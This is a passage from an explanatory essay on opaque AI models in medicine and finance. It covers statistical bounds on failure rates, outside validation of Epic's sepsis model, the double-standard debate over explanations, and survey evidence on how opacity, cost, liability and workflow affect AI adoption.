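Suppose the hospital tests its network on n patients and finds no serious failures. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. With 3,000 clean cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. The hospital needs about 30,000 clean cases to lower the bound to 0.01%. A single failure in the 3,000 would raise it to about 0.16%.

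Even if the rate of serious failures is at most 0.1%, a hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year could have 100 of them a year. Testers also need to know the right answer for every test case, or they will count failures as successes. For cancers that take years to appear, getting 30,000 reliable answers could be very expensive.

The calculation depends heavily on the cases being independent. If the 3,000 images come from 30 scanners, and the network either works on a scanner or fails on it completely, the hospital has effectively run 30 tests. The bound is then 9.5%, nearly a hundred times higher.

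A test result also applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 test patients have a metal implant. Even with no failures among them, the failure rate for such patients could still be as high as 4.9%. At that rate, they would add 0.1 percentage points to this hospital's overall failure rate, because they make up only 2% of its patients. At an orthopaedic hospital where 20% of patients have implants, they would add almost a full percentage point. Testing several hundred patients with implants would narrow this uncertainty much faster than testing 30,000 more patients with the original mix.

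The hospital therefore has to decide which patients to test, and explanations can help it choose. An engineer who learns that a network responds to markers at the edge of an image can collect images without those markers. Krishnan's advice to pursue the goal directly works well here once somebody knows what to test.

### Outside tests of the Epic sepsis model

Epic, an American maker of medical-record software, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a well-known case of hospitals relying on a vendor's results. The model was a form of logistic regression, which is simple enough to read, and it was opaque only because Epic kept the details proprietary.

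*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model had an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

At the alert threshold studied, the model would have flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model did identify 183 patients with sepsis (7% of cases) who hadn't received antibiotics in time, and an alert might have made the most difference for these patients.

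Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Tuning the threshold could have reduced either the false alarms or the missed cases, but not changed the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A fairer objection is that the study covered only one hospital system and defined sepsis differently from Epic, which may explain part of the gap.

A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), found that such a model can look better than it is when its evaluation includes predictions made after doctors already suspect sepsis. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to act on their suspicions, the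 model did about as well as guessing.

The model was probably picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they had ordered. This is the same problem as with the chest drain. The score of 0.87 came from a test on real patients, but a hospital that looked only at that score wouldn't have learned whether the model could warn doctors of anything they didn't already know.

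The researchers found the model's weak performance through an outside test, without access to its weights. That test would have been enough for a hospital deciding whether to buy the model. Access to the weights might also have helped, since a doctor could have noticed inputs that reflect treatment already under way.

### The charge of a double standard

Defenders of opaque models often say that people are opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold software to a higher standard than human decision-makers. A judge or doctor explains a decision by referring to beliefs, evidence and goals, and nobody asks how her neurons produced it. Zerilli and colleagues think software should have to provide the same kind of practical explanation, not an account of its inner machinery.

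People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, participants looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. Many who missed a switch gave confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the face they had rejected had.

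The objection that machines are held to a higher standard than people works well against anyone who demands an account of every parameter. The Court of Justice instead requires Dun & Bradstreet to provide something close to what people expect from a loan officer, a short statement of which facts counted and how. The American rule on refusing credit has no double standard, because lenders must meet the same requirement to give reasons whether a person or a machine made the decision.

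But there are good reasons to treat people and models differently in other respects. People make different mistakes from one another, so if a radiologist misses a tumour, a colleague may well see it. Hospitals that run the same network on the same image will all get the same wrong answer, so a fault in a widely sold model can affect patients at many hospitals at once.

Colleagues can also question a doctor, and they know roughly how human judgement fails. They expect a doctor to make more mistakes when tired, but not to diagnose pneumonia from a metal token in the corner of an X-ray. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) go further and defend a double standard, arguing that it can be right to ask for explanations of an algorithm's design that nobody would ask of a person.

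People's reasons can be hidden too, which is at least as good an argument for testing people more as for requiring less explanation from models. If a hospital tested its radiologists and its network on the same 3,000 X-rays, it could compare their errors directly, and it would matter less whose reasons were more hidden. Hidden reasons would still matter to a loan applicant who wanted to challenge a refusal.

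### Worry about opacity and growth in use

*Building AI trust* (McKinsey, 2024) reported that 40% of survey respondents saw explainability as a key risk in adopting generative AI, while only 17% were working to reduce it. This suggests that many organisations adopted generative AI without solving the problem. Respondents who named the risk did not necessarily cancel projects because of it.

AI use has kept growing in 2026. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Most of these agents run on large language models, which are much harder to interpret than the seven-million-parameter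 pneumonia network. McKinsey also found that the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%, so companies may be adopting AI faster than they learn to benefit from it.

These figures show that opacity hasn't stopped adoption, but not how fast adoption would have grown if the models had been explainable. Much of the growth is probably in work where people can check the output. A programmer can run the code a model writes, and a manager can read an email it drafts before sending it. Neither needs to know why the model chose a particular function or phrase.

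Regulated firms use opaque models too, but more cautiously. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% were using AI. Only 34% said they completely understood the AI technologies they used, and 46% said they understood them partly. The firms rated 62% of their uses as low in importance and 16% as high. Only 2% involved fully autonomous decisions. About four in five of the firms using AI had some method of explaining it.

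Opacity may therefore affect where these firms use models more than whether they use them. But the survey can't separate the effect of opacity from that of other reasons for caution, such as the consequences of a wrong decision. A bank might keep people involved in decisions on large loans even if its model were fully explainable.

Organisations that have explanation methods often keep them for their engineers. Brookings describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations, based on about 30 interviews, in which most explanations served internal purposes such as checking models for spurious correlations. The organisations struggled to give users explanations because doing so posed privacy risks and good explanations were hard to produce in real time. All 20 were already using these methods, so the study provides little evidence about organisations that had given up on AI because they couldn't explain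 it.

People may reject an algorithm even when its rules are easy to understand. In 2020, officials in England assigned exam grades using a simple algorithm that took account of each school's past results. Students objected because they understood what it did. Brookings notes that the algorithm favoured rich schools and that students protested in cities around the country.

### Cost, liability and workflow

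Surveys that ask broadly about barriers to AI find many besides opacity. In IBM's Global AI Adoption Index for 2023, IT professionals most often said that limited skills (33%), overly complex data (25%) and ethical concerns (23%) were preventing AI deployment, followed by difficult integration (22%) and price (21%). Opacity could be part of the ethical concerns, but it wasn't listed separately among these leading answers. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), based on Census Bureau data, found that American businesses not planning to use AI most often said it didn't apply to their work, which an explanation of the model wouldn't change.

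Practical problems in a clinic can prevent staff from using a tool that performs well in the laboratory. When clinics in Thailand tried a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease, it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images because they weren't clear enough, according to a 2020 study by Beede and colleagues. Poor lighting was one cause, and slow internet connections delayed results. Nurses had to retake photographs or send patients elsewhere. Better lighting and faster connections would have helped these clinics more than heatmaps. Similarly, in the American hospital with three equally opaque tools, which department used its tool depended more on time and the chance to check an output than on opacity.

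Liability is harder to separate from opacity. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where nobody is clearly responsible for choosing, testing, monitoring and correcting a clinical system. Its cases include the Epic model and the Thai screening project. A hospital can assign these duties in a contract without understanding the model. But if a patient is harmed, an opaque model makes it harder to determine whether the cause was the vendor's training data, the hospital's scanner or the doctor's decision. An insurer may charge more because of that uncertainty, or a hospital's lawyers may refuse to approve the purchase. A survey would then record the obstacle as cost or liability.

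Deploying an opaque model can also take more work. A hospital that can't inspect a model has to test it more thoroughly on its own patients and repeat the tests after each update. If each round of testing uses 3,000 cases and a radiologist spends two minutes on each case, a round takes 100 hours of her time.

A bank whose project has stalled could find out how much opacity matters by offering its compliance staff, lawyers and loan officers a readable model with similar accuracy. If they approve it, opacity was probably the main obstacle. If they object that the readable model doesn't fit the loan software, or that nobody has agreed who pays for mistakes, an explanation tool for the original model is unlikely to help.
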